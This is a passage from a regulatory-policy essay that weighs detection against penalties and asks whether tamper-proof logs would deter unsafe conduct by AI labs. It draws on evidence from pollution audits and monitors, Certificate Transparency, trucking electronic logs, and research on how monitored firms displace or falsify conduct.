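A small rise in $p$ increases the left side in proportion to $F$, but also reduces it by whatever satisfaction the manager loses. If $F$ is large, the first effect is larger. If $F$ is tiny, better detection adds almost nothing to the expected penalty and may reduce goodwill more than it increases fear, as happened with the small fines for late parents in Haifa.

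If this is right, the worst policy is an intrusive logging rule backed by trivial penalties, which is a realistic prospect under SB 53. But there are other possible explanations. Earnhart and Friesen mention that managers may see a neighbor's penalty and conclude that the agency has spent its budget for the year. Regulators may also have stepped up enforcement in places where pollution was already getting worse. The basic pattern held up in the version published in 2023, in which Earnhart and Friesen again report separately on the case where certainty and severity are both high, and find both effective there.

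Asking managers directly produces a different ranking again. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2012) gave hypothetical scenarios to environmental managers at companies regulated under the Clean Water Act. The managers responded equally to a larger fine and a more likely one, as the formula $pF$ predicts for a company indifferent to risk. Their responses also depended on their company's culture and past penalties. Managers may be more inclined to multiply probability by fine when answering a questionnaire than when running a plant.

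Certainty deterred more than severity in one study and about as much in another. In the paper mills, the certainty that mattered was that of a penalty rather than of detection. These findings support no general rule, except that certainty and severity each have more effect when the other is not close to zero.

### Injuries, fraud and risky loans

Braithwaite, commenting on the 2016 meta-analysis, points out that policy makers value compliance with workplace safety law because they want fewer people hurt. The same is true of AI, where a company could fill in every required log entry without making its models any safer. Studies that measure harm directly therefore deserve more weight, even though there are few of them.

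California's workplace safety agency has randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been selected but weren't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Because the selection was random, the result isn't distorted by inspectors visiting bad employers more often. But it doesn't favor any of the three views, because an inspector finds hazards, can penalize the employer and explains how to fix problems in the same visit.

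Publicity can reach many more companies than an inspector can. In 2009, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared workplaces around employers just above that amount with workplaces around employers just below it. The press releases led nearby workplaces in the same industry to comply better and have fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their own workers would react.

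That mechanism could be powerful in AI, where a few hundred researchers can choose among employers. But it only works if staff at rival labs hear about a breach, and California keeps incident reports confidential.

Much corporate fraud can go undetected, even at companies that publish audited accounts. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to examine their accounts closely, as did journalists and investors. If, for example, this scrutiny exposes fraud at three companies in a hundred, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at one in a hundred similar companies, then ordinary scrutiny finds about a third of the fraud. They did estimate a detection rate of about a third,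 and concluded that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any year. The true detection rate is lower if even the intense scrutiny missed some cases.

This is good evidence for the detection-first view. Accounting fraud already carries heavy penalties, and the damage to a company's reputation is several times larger, yet fraud remains common. The weakness is in detection, since two-thirds of fraud goes unnoticed. With $d$ at one-third, a fraud pays unless the consequences of discovery are more than three times the gain. Making discovery certain would triple the expected cost of fraud without changing the penalties.

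A study of banking may offer the closest parallel to the worry about AI labs, because it concerns companies taking too much risk, whether or not they broke a rule. In 1983, the regulator of American savings and loan institutions moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff left instead of moving, and examinations in the region dropped. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) that institutions there then grew faster and put more money into risky property loans than similar ones elsewhere. They also failed more often in later years, at considerable public expense.

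The institutions had the same kind of books and the same legal duties as before, but they lost people who came to read those books and could object. Savings and loans, however, had a special reason to gamble, since the government insured their deposits and would bear much of the loss. AI labs have no deposit insurance, but they impose risks on outsiders that they could never pay for in full, which distorts their choices in a similar direction.

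### From paper mills to AI labs

News of a penalty should travel faster among AI labs than it did among paper mills, because there are only a few labs, their lawyers follow each other's cases, and staff move between them. A judgment against OpenAI would probably change what Google and Anthropic expect from California, even if the sum were small. Failure to punish a breach would also change expectations. Chalfin and McCrary note that people with little experience of crime tend to overestimate the risk of arrest, and lower their estimate as they offend and get away with it. A new AI law may deter most in its first year, while nobody knows how the state will use it, and lose much of that effect if the state doesn't respond to the first clear breach.

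A small market also gives the regulator fewer chances to build a reputation for enforcement. The water authorities dealt with hundreds of plants that reported every month, so they didn't have to wait long for a suitable case to make an example of. A lab releases only a handful of major models a year, so California might go several years without a strong case, and any company it did pursue could spend more on lawyers than the state.

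The comparison between paper mills and AI labs is weakest on how much a company gains by breaking the rules. A paper mill that exceeded its limits for a month presumably saved a modest amount on treatment, so a $48,000 fine was at least not far from the gain. If a week's lead over a rival is worth $50 million to a lab, a $1 million fine is only 2% of the gain, and the mills' reaction gives little reason to think the lab would respond the same way. To be deterred, the lab would have to see the fine as a sign of something worse to come, such as a lawsuit, a lost contract or a stricter law.

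The multiplication also shows why it is a mistake to ask which factor is better in general. Take the $50 million breach again, with the $138 million maximum that the EU could have imposed on Anthropic based on its 2025 revenue. Suppose outsiders would find 30% of such breaches, and the regulator would impose the full fine in 10% of the cases it found:

| Chance of discovery | Chance of a fine once discovered | Expected penalty |
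|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | $4.1 million |
| 90% | 10% | $12.4 million |
| 30% | 50% | $20.7 million |
| 90% | 50% | $62.1 million |

Better logs triple the expected penalty and a more determined regulator multiplies it by five, but deterring the breach takes both. It is more useful for a regulator to ask which factor it can raise the most at the lowest cost. That factor was detection for accounting fraud and the willingness to fine for the paper mills. Nobody has estimated either probability for AI labs.

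Average effects are also less reassuring for AI labs than for ordinary workplaces. Cutting injuries by 9.4% across hundreds of workplaces prevents many injuries, and it hardly matters which employers improve. If the danger is a single catastrophic failure, a rule that makes four labs more careful and leaves the fifth unchanged may achieve much less than the average suggests. None of these studies had enough very large companies to show how the least careful one behaves.

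The evidence fits deployers better, because they look much more like the workplaces and chemical plants in these studies. Thousands of hospitals, banks and employers use AI, they make the same kinds of decisions every day, and an ordinary fine can exceed what they save by switching off human oversight. A regulator could inspect a random selection of them, publish the findings and measure whether the others improved.

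## Do records that cannot be altered change what companies do?

Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat have come close to testing a logging rule. Over about a decade, they worked with much the same group of economists to make factory audits more honest, then to put monitors in chimneys, and finally to charge factories for the pollution those monitors recorded. Factories polluted less when the audits became honest and when factories had to pay for their pollution. The economists detected no change in pollution when regulators only received better data, which they couldn't use to penalize anyone.

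### Honest audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own outside auditor. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some of the tests. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% did. They also reported that nearly three-quarters of plants were just below the limit, when only 19% were.

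Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement for the existing audit system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and kept the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants, and a common fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew that their work might be checked this way, but not when. In the second year, they also earned a bonus for accuracy.

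Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant that had failed. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that cut would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd.

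This is the best experimental evidence for the detection-first view, but Gujarat's pollution regulator was already using penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants, at least temporarily. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, and those were the plants that cleaned up. The experiment therefore raised $d$, the chance of discovery, for companies that already had good reason to fear penalties. More frequent inspections seem to have achieved much less. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) cites other research in India in which they had no substantial effect on compliance or pollution, because so much depended on the regulator's discretion.

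The new system changed how auditors were appointed, paid and supervised at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. India has since adopted the change in appointment nationally. Under rules issued in 2025, the authorities assign registered environmental auditors to companies at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

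### Monitors without penalties

The nearest industrial equivalent of an automatic log is a continuous emissions monitor, a sensor in a chimney that measures pollution minute by minute and sends the readings to the regulator. In *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when the Gujarat board required factories in the city of Surat, most of them textile plants, to install these monitors in stages. The plants were randomly assigned to install them early or late, so the economists could compare 141 early plants with 139 late ones.

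Each week the board used the data to identify the five plants with the worst readings and warned them by text message and email. A plant that stayed on the list got a letter after the second week, a meeting after the third and a visit after the fourth. At the visit, an inspector took a sample by hand, and only that sample could lead to a penalty, because Indian rules did not accept monitor readings as grounds for punishment. A heavy polluter could therefore avoid the visit by ranking sixth-worst in one week out of four.

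By June 2019, 97% of the early plants were sending data and none of the late ones were. The early plants were not detectably cleaner by any measure the economists tried. Hand samples averaged 185 milligrams of particulates per cubic meter, above the limit of 150. The early plants were about 20 milligrams lower than the late ones, but the margin of error ran from 76 lower to 37 higher. Observers who graded the darkness of the smoke from outside the gates found no difference, and the early plants had not spent detectably more on filters.

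The trial found no effect, but it was too small to rule one out. About 40% of the late plants had already installed a monitor that wasn't sending data, and having one may have made their managers more careful. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same rollout using the board's routine samples from 197 plants. Its best estimate was that pollution fell by 6%, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. So the monitors may have helped somewhat, but a large effect is unlikely.

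The trial suggests that a logging rule's success could depend on whether a court or regulator can accept log entries as evidence of a breach. If not, a lab may have little to fear from even complete logs. The law could state that log entries are admissible and that a mismatch between a record and its earlier commitment is enough to open a case.

In 2017 the board discovered that monitors read consistently low when the plants had done their own calibration. Independent technicians recalibrated them and found much higher emissions. No commitment would have fixed this weakness, because a hash chain would have preserved the low readings just as it would have preserved the old auditors' false reports. The board found both errors by having someone else repeat the measurement. An AI regulator could do the same by having outsiders rerun a random fifth of a lab's safety tests, as the engineering colleges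 did with pollution readings.

### The same monitors with payments attached

In 2019 the board started a market in pollution permits in Surat. It ordered all 318 large coal-burning plants in the experiment to install monitors, then randomly assigned 162 to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules. Both groups had the same kind of record, so comparing them comes close to measuring the effect of adding payments to such records.

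The board set a limit on the total particulates that the 162 plants could emit. Each permit covered one kilogram. Plants received 80% of the permits free, could buy the rest at auction, and could trade with one another. About once a month, the market operator compared each plant's permits with its recorded emissions for the period. A plant that fell short paid a fine of 200 rupees per missing kilogram, which the board took from a deposit the plant had paid in advance.

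Permits traded for between 5 and 16 rupees. At a price of 10 rupees, a plant that emitted a kilogram without a permit saved 10 rupees and owed 200, so even a 5% chance of paying would have made the breach unprofitable. Payment was in fact almost certain, as the board showed in the first period, when two plants exceeded their permits. One paid. The other had never posted its deposit, so the board closed it for two weeks, until it did so and paid a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

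Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. They held enough permits in 99% of cases, whereas only 66% of the same plants had met the old limit before the experiment. The old rules had allowed harsher punishments, including closure, but the board imposed them rarely and unpredictably. Payments therefore mostly raised $s$, the probability that a discovered breach leads to a penalty, and lowered the size of the typical penalty. An AI regulator could similarly require a lab to pay a deposit before releasing a model. The state could then collect a fine from it without first suing the lab, though the lab could still contest the fine.

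Some of the improvement came from stricter limits rather than better enforcement. The board first set the limit at 280 tons a month, its guess at what would match the old rules, then cut it to 170 after finding it too generous. The market also let plants choose the cheapest way to comply, which reduced their running costs for pollution control by an estimated 11% at the same level of emissions. The experiment can't fully separate these changes from the effect of the fines. Still, the plants outside the market also had monitors, and they continued to pollute more than the plants in it.

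Michael Greenstone, one of the economists, told Think Global Health that halfway through the experiment, firms outside the market were lobbying to join it. Businesses may prefer a small, predictable charge to a slight risk of closure.

### The price of a missing reading

Monitors in Surat often sent nothing, and factories blamed their internet connections. The board could rarely prove otherwise, so it changed what a gap would cost. The market charged a plant for missing hours according to a table, which Greenstone and colleagues reproduce in their appendix:

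| Share of the week with data | Emissions assumed for the missing time |
|---|---|
| more than 95% | the plant's own average that week |
| 80–95% | a level above 75% of its own readings that week |
| 50–80% | a level above 90% of its own readings that week |
| 1–50% | a level above 90% of its readings over the three months before the period |
| less than 1% | a flat 8.08 kilograms an hour |

A typical plant emitted about 3.6 kilograms an hour, or about 605 kilograms in a week of running day and night. If its monitor sent no data that week, the plant would need permits for about 1,357 kilograms. At 10 rupees a permit, the missing data would cost it an extra 7,500 rupees. Greenstone told Think Global Health that everyone's monitors suddenly started working.

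The data support a milder version of this story. Plants in the market reported more throughout the experiment, but those outside it largely caught up without facing any such charge, so the rule probably did more to speed up the improvement than to cause it. The dirtiest plants could also gain by withholding data. A plant that emitted 12 kilograms an hour would have paid less by sending none, because missing data were charged at a flat rate of only 8.08 kilograms an hour. To prevent this, the default must be worse for the company than anything the missing data might show.

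Some gaps in the data were innocent. When the market reopened in December 2020 after the first COVID-19 lockdown, many plants were still closed and their monitors were sending no data, so smoke they hadn't produced was counted against them. They petitioned the board, which accepted the explanation and gave them permits to cover the difference. Without those permits, 37 plants would have broken the rules through no fault of their own. Missing data was therefore treated as the worst case unless the company could prove otherwise, which moved the burden of proof to the party that knew what had happened.

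A logging rule for AI could borrow this approach. If a lab's log had a gap while a model was serving customers, the regulator could presume that the promised filter was off during the gap unless the lab produced backups or other evidence. The lab would then have little reason to let its logging fail. The default is harder to choose for AI than for smoke. An engineer can estimate the most smoke a boiler could emit, but nobody can put a ceiling on what a lab might gain or risk in an unrecorded hour. Chimneys are also hard to hide, whereas logs of AI computing, like electronic logs in trucks, cover only the activity that passes through the device.

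### Corrected reports in China

China's government began automating its air monitoring in 2012, and reported pollution immediately went up. Until then, city officials had collected the readings and passed them to Beijing without any check. They had a motive to underreport pollution, because their promotion depended partly on meeting targets. Under the new system, the stations sent their data directly and in real time. The instruments for measuring PM10, a common class of particulates, stayed the same, so only how the data was reported changed.

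*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) examined 654 stations in 123 Chinese cities around the date they switched to automated pollution monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, which is 35% of the average after the switch. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had not become dirtier. Of the 74 cities with enough data to study separately, 33 had clearly been underreporting. Online searches for face masks tripled, perhaps because people learned how bad the air was, but a publicity campaign ran at the same time, so the cause is uncertain.

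This is strong evidence that a direct feed can stop people from altering data on the way to the regulator. But those people were officials, and satellite data showed no immediate improvement in factory emissions. The study therefore supports the claim that automatic records are more accurate, but it provides little evidence about whether they make companies behave better.

Axbard and Deng studied 177 smaller cities where the central government introduced 552 new monitoring stations in 2015. Firms within ten kilometers of a station became 60% more likely to face enforcement for air pollution than firms further away in the same city. Each additional station raised a city's enforcement by about 20% and cut its pollution by about 3%. These effects appeared only where the mayor was young enough to hope for promotion.

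Mayors who wanted promotion also had a reason to distort the data. Some local officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government responded by handing the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then began giving other public contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The chance that a city had given its monitoring firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these deals, reported pollution fell while satellite readings stayed flat, and factories near the stations faced less enforcement. The paper roughly estimates that collusion undid 65% to 130% of what the reform had achieved in the cities that made such deals. Again, the effect came from leaders who were still eligible for promotion.

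The Gujarat reform was based on the assumption that an auditor will be honest if the factory doesn't pay for the audit. The Chinese cities didn't pay for the monitoring either, but they found another way to pay the monitors. An AI lab could do much the same by giving a consulting contract to the firm that checks its logs. The firm's independence therefore depends on all its business with the lab, as well as on who appoints it and pays for the audit.

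### Public logs of website certificates

The closest technical precedent for verifiable AI logs already protects most of the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site therefore presents a certificate, a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can usually issue a certificate for any address.

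In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created a false certificate for Google's sites. Someone then used it to intercept the Gmail traffic of users in Iran. Google could not have found the certificate by searching, because no public list of certificates existed.

Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper proposed a remedy in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). An authority submits each certificate to public logs, usually before issuing it. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate, normally within a day. The website presents the timestamps with its certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. Google Chrome has applied this rule to all certificates issued since the end of April 2018.

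These logs use hashes differently from the simple chain described earlier. The operator hashes the certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single string, the root, remains. To prove that one certificate is among $n$ in the log, the operator has to supply only about

$$\log_2 n$$

hashes. For a billion certificates that is 30, so an ordinary computer can check the proof almost instantly. A similar proof establishes that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, but they would discover this if they compared roots. Browsers also want timestamps from more than one log.

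Anyone can read the logs, and website owners have a good reason to. Google explained in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015) that in September 2015 it noticed a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The certificate came from Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, a security company that was then one of the largest issuers in the world. Symantec itself had logged the certificate, because Chrome already required authorities to log the most rigorously checked type.

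Symantec said employees had created the certificate for an internal test, and it dismissed them. In its first report, the company admitted to 23 such test certificates. Google found more within minutes by searching the logs, and Symantec then found another 164 for existing web addresses and 2,458 for addresses nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, almost two years before Google required this of all other issuers.

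In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate-monitoring business, found more than a hundred further suspicious certificates in the logs. Many came from CrossCert, a South Korean partner that could issue certificates in Symantec's name. By March, Google's Ryan Sleevi said that at least 30,000 certificates, issued over several years, were in question. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only 127 were improper. The two companies disagreed partly about what counted as a breach. Google objected to every certificate that Symantec's partners had issued without proper supervision, even if its contents were correct.

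Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system in stages, ending in October 2018, and other browser makers took similar steps, which made those certificates useless for ordinary websites. By then Symantec had sold the business to its competitor DigiCert for about $950 million and a roughly 30% stake in DigiCert. No court or regulator had to act, but the process took three years from the first discovery. Browser makers had dropped DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt within weeks. Symantec was harder to drop because it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015, and removing it overnight would have broken a large part of the web.

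We don't know how many false certificates the logs prevented, because nobody has run a trial in which only some authorities had to log. Some of the false certificates that Ayer found were issued in the second half of 2016, when Symantec already knew that everything it issued would become public. Near-certain exposure didn't prevent them, most likely because they resulted from a partner's carelessness rather than a calculated decision. The logs did allow outsiders to find the problem, and browser makers could then remove a careless company from the system.

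A public log exposes problems only if someone checks it carefully. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a popular service. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs its own monitoring service, but it learned of them only in September 2025, when someone else pointed them out. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admitted that its alerts had not covered certificates for numerical addresses and that it had not filtered its alerts well enough.

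### What an AI version would lack

Certificate Transparency suits AI in one important respect, because companies can't do business without the log. If a certificate authority leaves a certificate out of the logs, its customer's website stops working in major browsers. Omissions therefore carry an automatic penalty, much as missing readings did in the Surat table. An AI version could require each new model to carry a signed timestamp proving that the developer had logged its safety report, and cloud companies and large customers could refuse models without one.

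A gatekeeper as independent as a browser maker would be harder to find for AI. Google lost nothing directly when Symantec's certificates stopped working, and false certificates put its own users at risk. The obvious gatekeepers for AI are the cloud companies that sell access to models, and some of them own stakes in the labs. A model is also harder to replace than a certificate. A website could buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere, but a company that has built its software around one model would have to rebuild and retest that software. Labs might be at least as hard to drop as Symantec was. A lab that uses a model only internally doesn't need a gatekeeper's approval.

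Recognizing a breach is the larger difficulty. Google knew at once that it hadn't ordered the Thawte certificate, because a website's owner knows which certificates it has requested. No outsider knows as well what belongs in a lab's log. The lab also could not publish the most revealing entries, because they contain trade secrets or users' private conversations.

People outside the lab could recognize some false entries. If a public log stated that an independent evaluator had tested a particular version of a model for three weeks, the evaluator would know whether that was true. A deployer could check whether the version it was paying for appeared in the log, and anyone could compare the date of a safety report with the date of release. A log limited to such facts would reveal few secrets and would be cheap to run with existing technology. It could expose a missing or late assessment, but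 detecting that someone had switched off a filter would still require an inspector with access to the private records.

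## Does unsafe conduct move to where nothing is recorded?

A log can deter only the conduct it records. If a company can get the same gain by a method the log doesn't record, it may switch to that method, which may be more dangerous. Criminologists call it displacement when unwanted conduct moves to a time, place or form that nobody monitors. The clearest example is American trucking, where a record-keeping rule made drivers keep to their legal working hours but apparently also made them drive faster.

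### Electronic logs in trucks

American truck drivers may usually drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period before they must rest. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. In December 2017 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) began requiring nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices, which take their data from the truck's engine. Drivers and their employers can make limited edits, but under the rule (FMCSA 2015) nobody can change the original record. The agency forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It expected only about a fifth of the rule's benefits to come from fewer crashes and the rest from reduced paperwork, which alone would save more than the rule cost.

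Drivers did obey the hours rule more often after the mandate. According to Supply Chain Dive, the share of roadside inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% during a period of light enforcement, and then to 2.5% after April 2018, when penalties for driving without a device increased. The share fell by about a third with the new records and by about a third again with stricter enforcement, though some of the second drop may have come from drivers who installed their devices late.

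Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied whether the roads became safer after electronic logs became mandatory in December 2017. They used four million inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the logs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them, and eight of these companies served as a control group, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas. If small and large companies would otherwise have followed the same trend, any new difference between them after December 2017 came from the mandate.

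Companies with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes at small companies did not fall relative to those at large ones, and may have risen. The three researchers also published simpler before-and-after figures in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, comparing roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018:

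| Size of company | Change in weekly unsafe-driving violations | Change in weekly crashes |
|---|---|---|
| one truck | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| two to six trucks | +18.6% | a similar rise |
| large companies that already had electronic logs | +6.5% | slight fall, not statistically significant |

Their explanation is that most of these drivers earn more when they drive farther. Suppose a driver used to drive 12 hours at 60 miles an hour, covering 720 miles, and log only 11 hours. If he has to log his hours accurately, he must stop after 11 hours, which is 660 miles at his old speed. He still has the same incentive to cover 720 miles, and to do so he has to average about 65 miles an hour.

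The study's data end less than nine months after the mandate began, so drivers and their customers had little time to adjust. One-truck businesses also differ from giant fleets in many ways, and 2018 was a boom year for freight. Even after Scott and colleagues controlled for shipping volumes and the number of registered companies, small companies showed no improvement over large ones. Some critics said that crashes caused by fatigue would be a better test. Balthrop replied in an interview (Lockridge 2022, *ELD Mandate*) that such crashes are hard to identify, and that violations are a less noisy measure because crashes in general depend on so many things.

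Violations are recorded only when an officer notices them. The US transport department told Congress that electronic logs let inspectors spend less time checking drivers' hours and more on other safety matters, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*. Officers may therefore have caught more speeding among small companies even if those drivers were no faster than before. Comparing them with the control group of large companies doesn't rule this out, because inspectors had been reading the large companies' electronic logs for years.

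The crash figures may also have been disappointing because long hours cause fewer crashes than the agency assumed. IIHS's *Large trucks*, a page by an insurers' research institute, describes the share of truck crashes involving fatigue as uncertain, although it cites a national study in which drivers who had broken the hours or logbook rules were more likely to have caused the crash. The transport department said it could not isolate the mandate's effect on safety, partly because it suspended the hours rules for some drivers during the pandemic. The evidence for extra speeding is fairly good, but the evidence that it cancelled the benefit of shorter hours is weaker.

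One objection to the study supports the idea of displacement. CCJ's *An Alternative Take on Speeding Violation Rates Under the ELD Mandate* reports the view of a critic who had seen speeding violations fall. He credited the wider systems that many companies bought along with their logging devices, because those systems also showed managers each truck's speed. If he is right, drivers slowed down where someone recorded their speed.

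### Cheating the log itself

Some companies kept breaking the hours rule by falsifying the electronic logs, for example by inventing a second driver. Lockridge's *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (2026) reports that manufacturers certify their own devices and that some worked with trucking companies to manipulate records. In November 2026 FMCSA removed 133 devices from its approved list. It had removed 38 in all of 2025, which FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* described as a surge. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, now wants independent certification like Canada's.

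Inspectors have also raised the penalty. Since April 2026 they have taken drivers off the road for tampering (Overdrive, *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation*, 2026). In May they looked specifically for tampering during a three-day inspection campaign. The companies they cited for it had an estimated 55.7% higher crash rate than other companies (Lockridge, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, 2026). The inspectors' association warns that this is only a correlation. A careless company probably falsifies logs and also neglects its brakes, so stopping the falsification might do little about the brakes. Tampering would still help inspectors decide which companies to inspect.

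Trucks built before model year 2000 don't need a device, so a company could escape the rule by running old trucks. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies do. FMCSA (2026) affirmed the exemption for older trucks. It also joined another agency in withdrawing a proposal to limit the speed of heavy vehicles, arguing that trucks slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard. The agencies may be right about the hazard, but their decision leaves no automatic check on speeding, which seems to have replaced long hours.

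### Oil, air, diesel and tax

Ship operators can save money by dumping oily waste at sea instead of paying a port to take it. Ben Vollaard, in *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime* (2017), studied illegal discharges in the North Sea, where Dutch inspectors patrol by aircraft. Darkness makes it much harder to collect the evidence needed for a conviction, and discharges shifted towards the night. Waiting for darkness is little trouble for a crew, especially in December, when a Dutch night lasts about 16 hours.

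Many American air-quality monitors used to take a reading only one day in six, on a schedule the government published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used daily satellite data to compare days when the monitors ran with days when they didn't, and found pollution about 1.6% lower on monitored days. Cities were also about 10% more likely to issue pollution warnings on those days, which suggests that local officials helped arrange the reduction. The difference is small, but it can be enough to keep a city near the legal limit in compliance.

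Volkswagen went much further. In 2015 the company admitted installing software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognized official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. The official test readings were accurate, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

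*Dodging the Taxman* (Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal, 2017) examines what happened when Ecuador's tax authority told some firms that they had reported less revenue than other sources showed. The firms that amended their returns raised their reported revenue, often to exactly the figure the authority had given them, but they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A firm that reported another $100,000 in revenue would therefore have reported only $4,000 more profit and, at a 25% tax rate, paid $1,000 more tax instead of $25,000. The authority could check revenue against outside records but had much less information about costs.

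### When displacement is small

In all of these cases the offenders knew what the authority checked, and could get much the same gain elsewhere at little expense. Both conditions fit into the basic formula. Write $k$ for the cost of moving a breach out of the log's reach and $p_u$ for the probability of a penalty there. The breach still pays if

$$g > k + p_uF.$$

The earlier breach was worth $2 million to the company and carried a $10 million fine. Good logs raised the expected penalty to $2.7 million, enough to deter it. If the company could commit the same breach on machines outside the logging system, with only a 5% chance of the fine, the expected penalty would be $500,000. The breach would still be profitable if moving it cost less than $1.5 million.

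This is a new argument for the consequences-first view. A larger fine raises the expected penalty for any conduct that might be discovered, while a better log raises it only for conduct the log covers. With a $30 million fine, the expected penalty on the unlogged machines would be $1.5 million, and moving the conduct there would have to cost less than $500,000 to be worthwhile.

Displacement is far from inevitable. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects, such as better lighting or locks. They found displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the project had not targeted. When crime moved to nearby places, the increase there usually offset only part of the gain. Displacement may be more likely among companies, because they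 plan more than burglars do and can pay people to look for gaps in a rule.

Monitoring can improve unrecorded conduct in businesses too. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, in *Cleaning House* (2015), studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, and the same employees sold more. Stealing and selling competed for the waiters' attention, so they put more effort into selling when stealing became harder. The truck drivers, by contrast, covered fewer miles if they cut either their hours or their speed, so giving up one form of unsafe driving made the other more tempting.

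The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general principle in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that if an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, workers take effort away from the others whenever the tasks compete for their time. The employer can then do better by rewarding the measured tasks less strongly. Similarly, heavy penalties for missing log entries could do harm if the entries are easy to produce but the careful work behind them is hard.

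### Where AI work could escape a log

The closest AI parallel to trucking is a lab that rushes its safety tests, which requires no hidden computers. For example, a lab might have promised five tests and have 20 days before a release. Without a log, it runs two of them properly, at ten days each, and skips the rest. With a log, it runs all five, at four days each. The log is complete, but the lab may have replaced two good tests with five poor ones. As with the drivers, the deadline hasn't changed, so the lab saves time by lowering the quality of the work, which a log hardly records. This seems the most likely form of displacement, because it requires little money and no lying.

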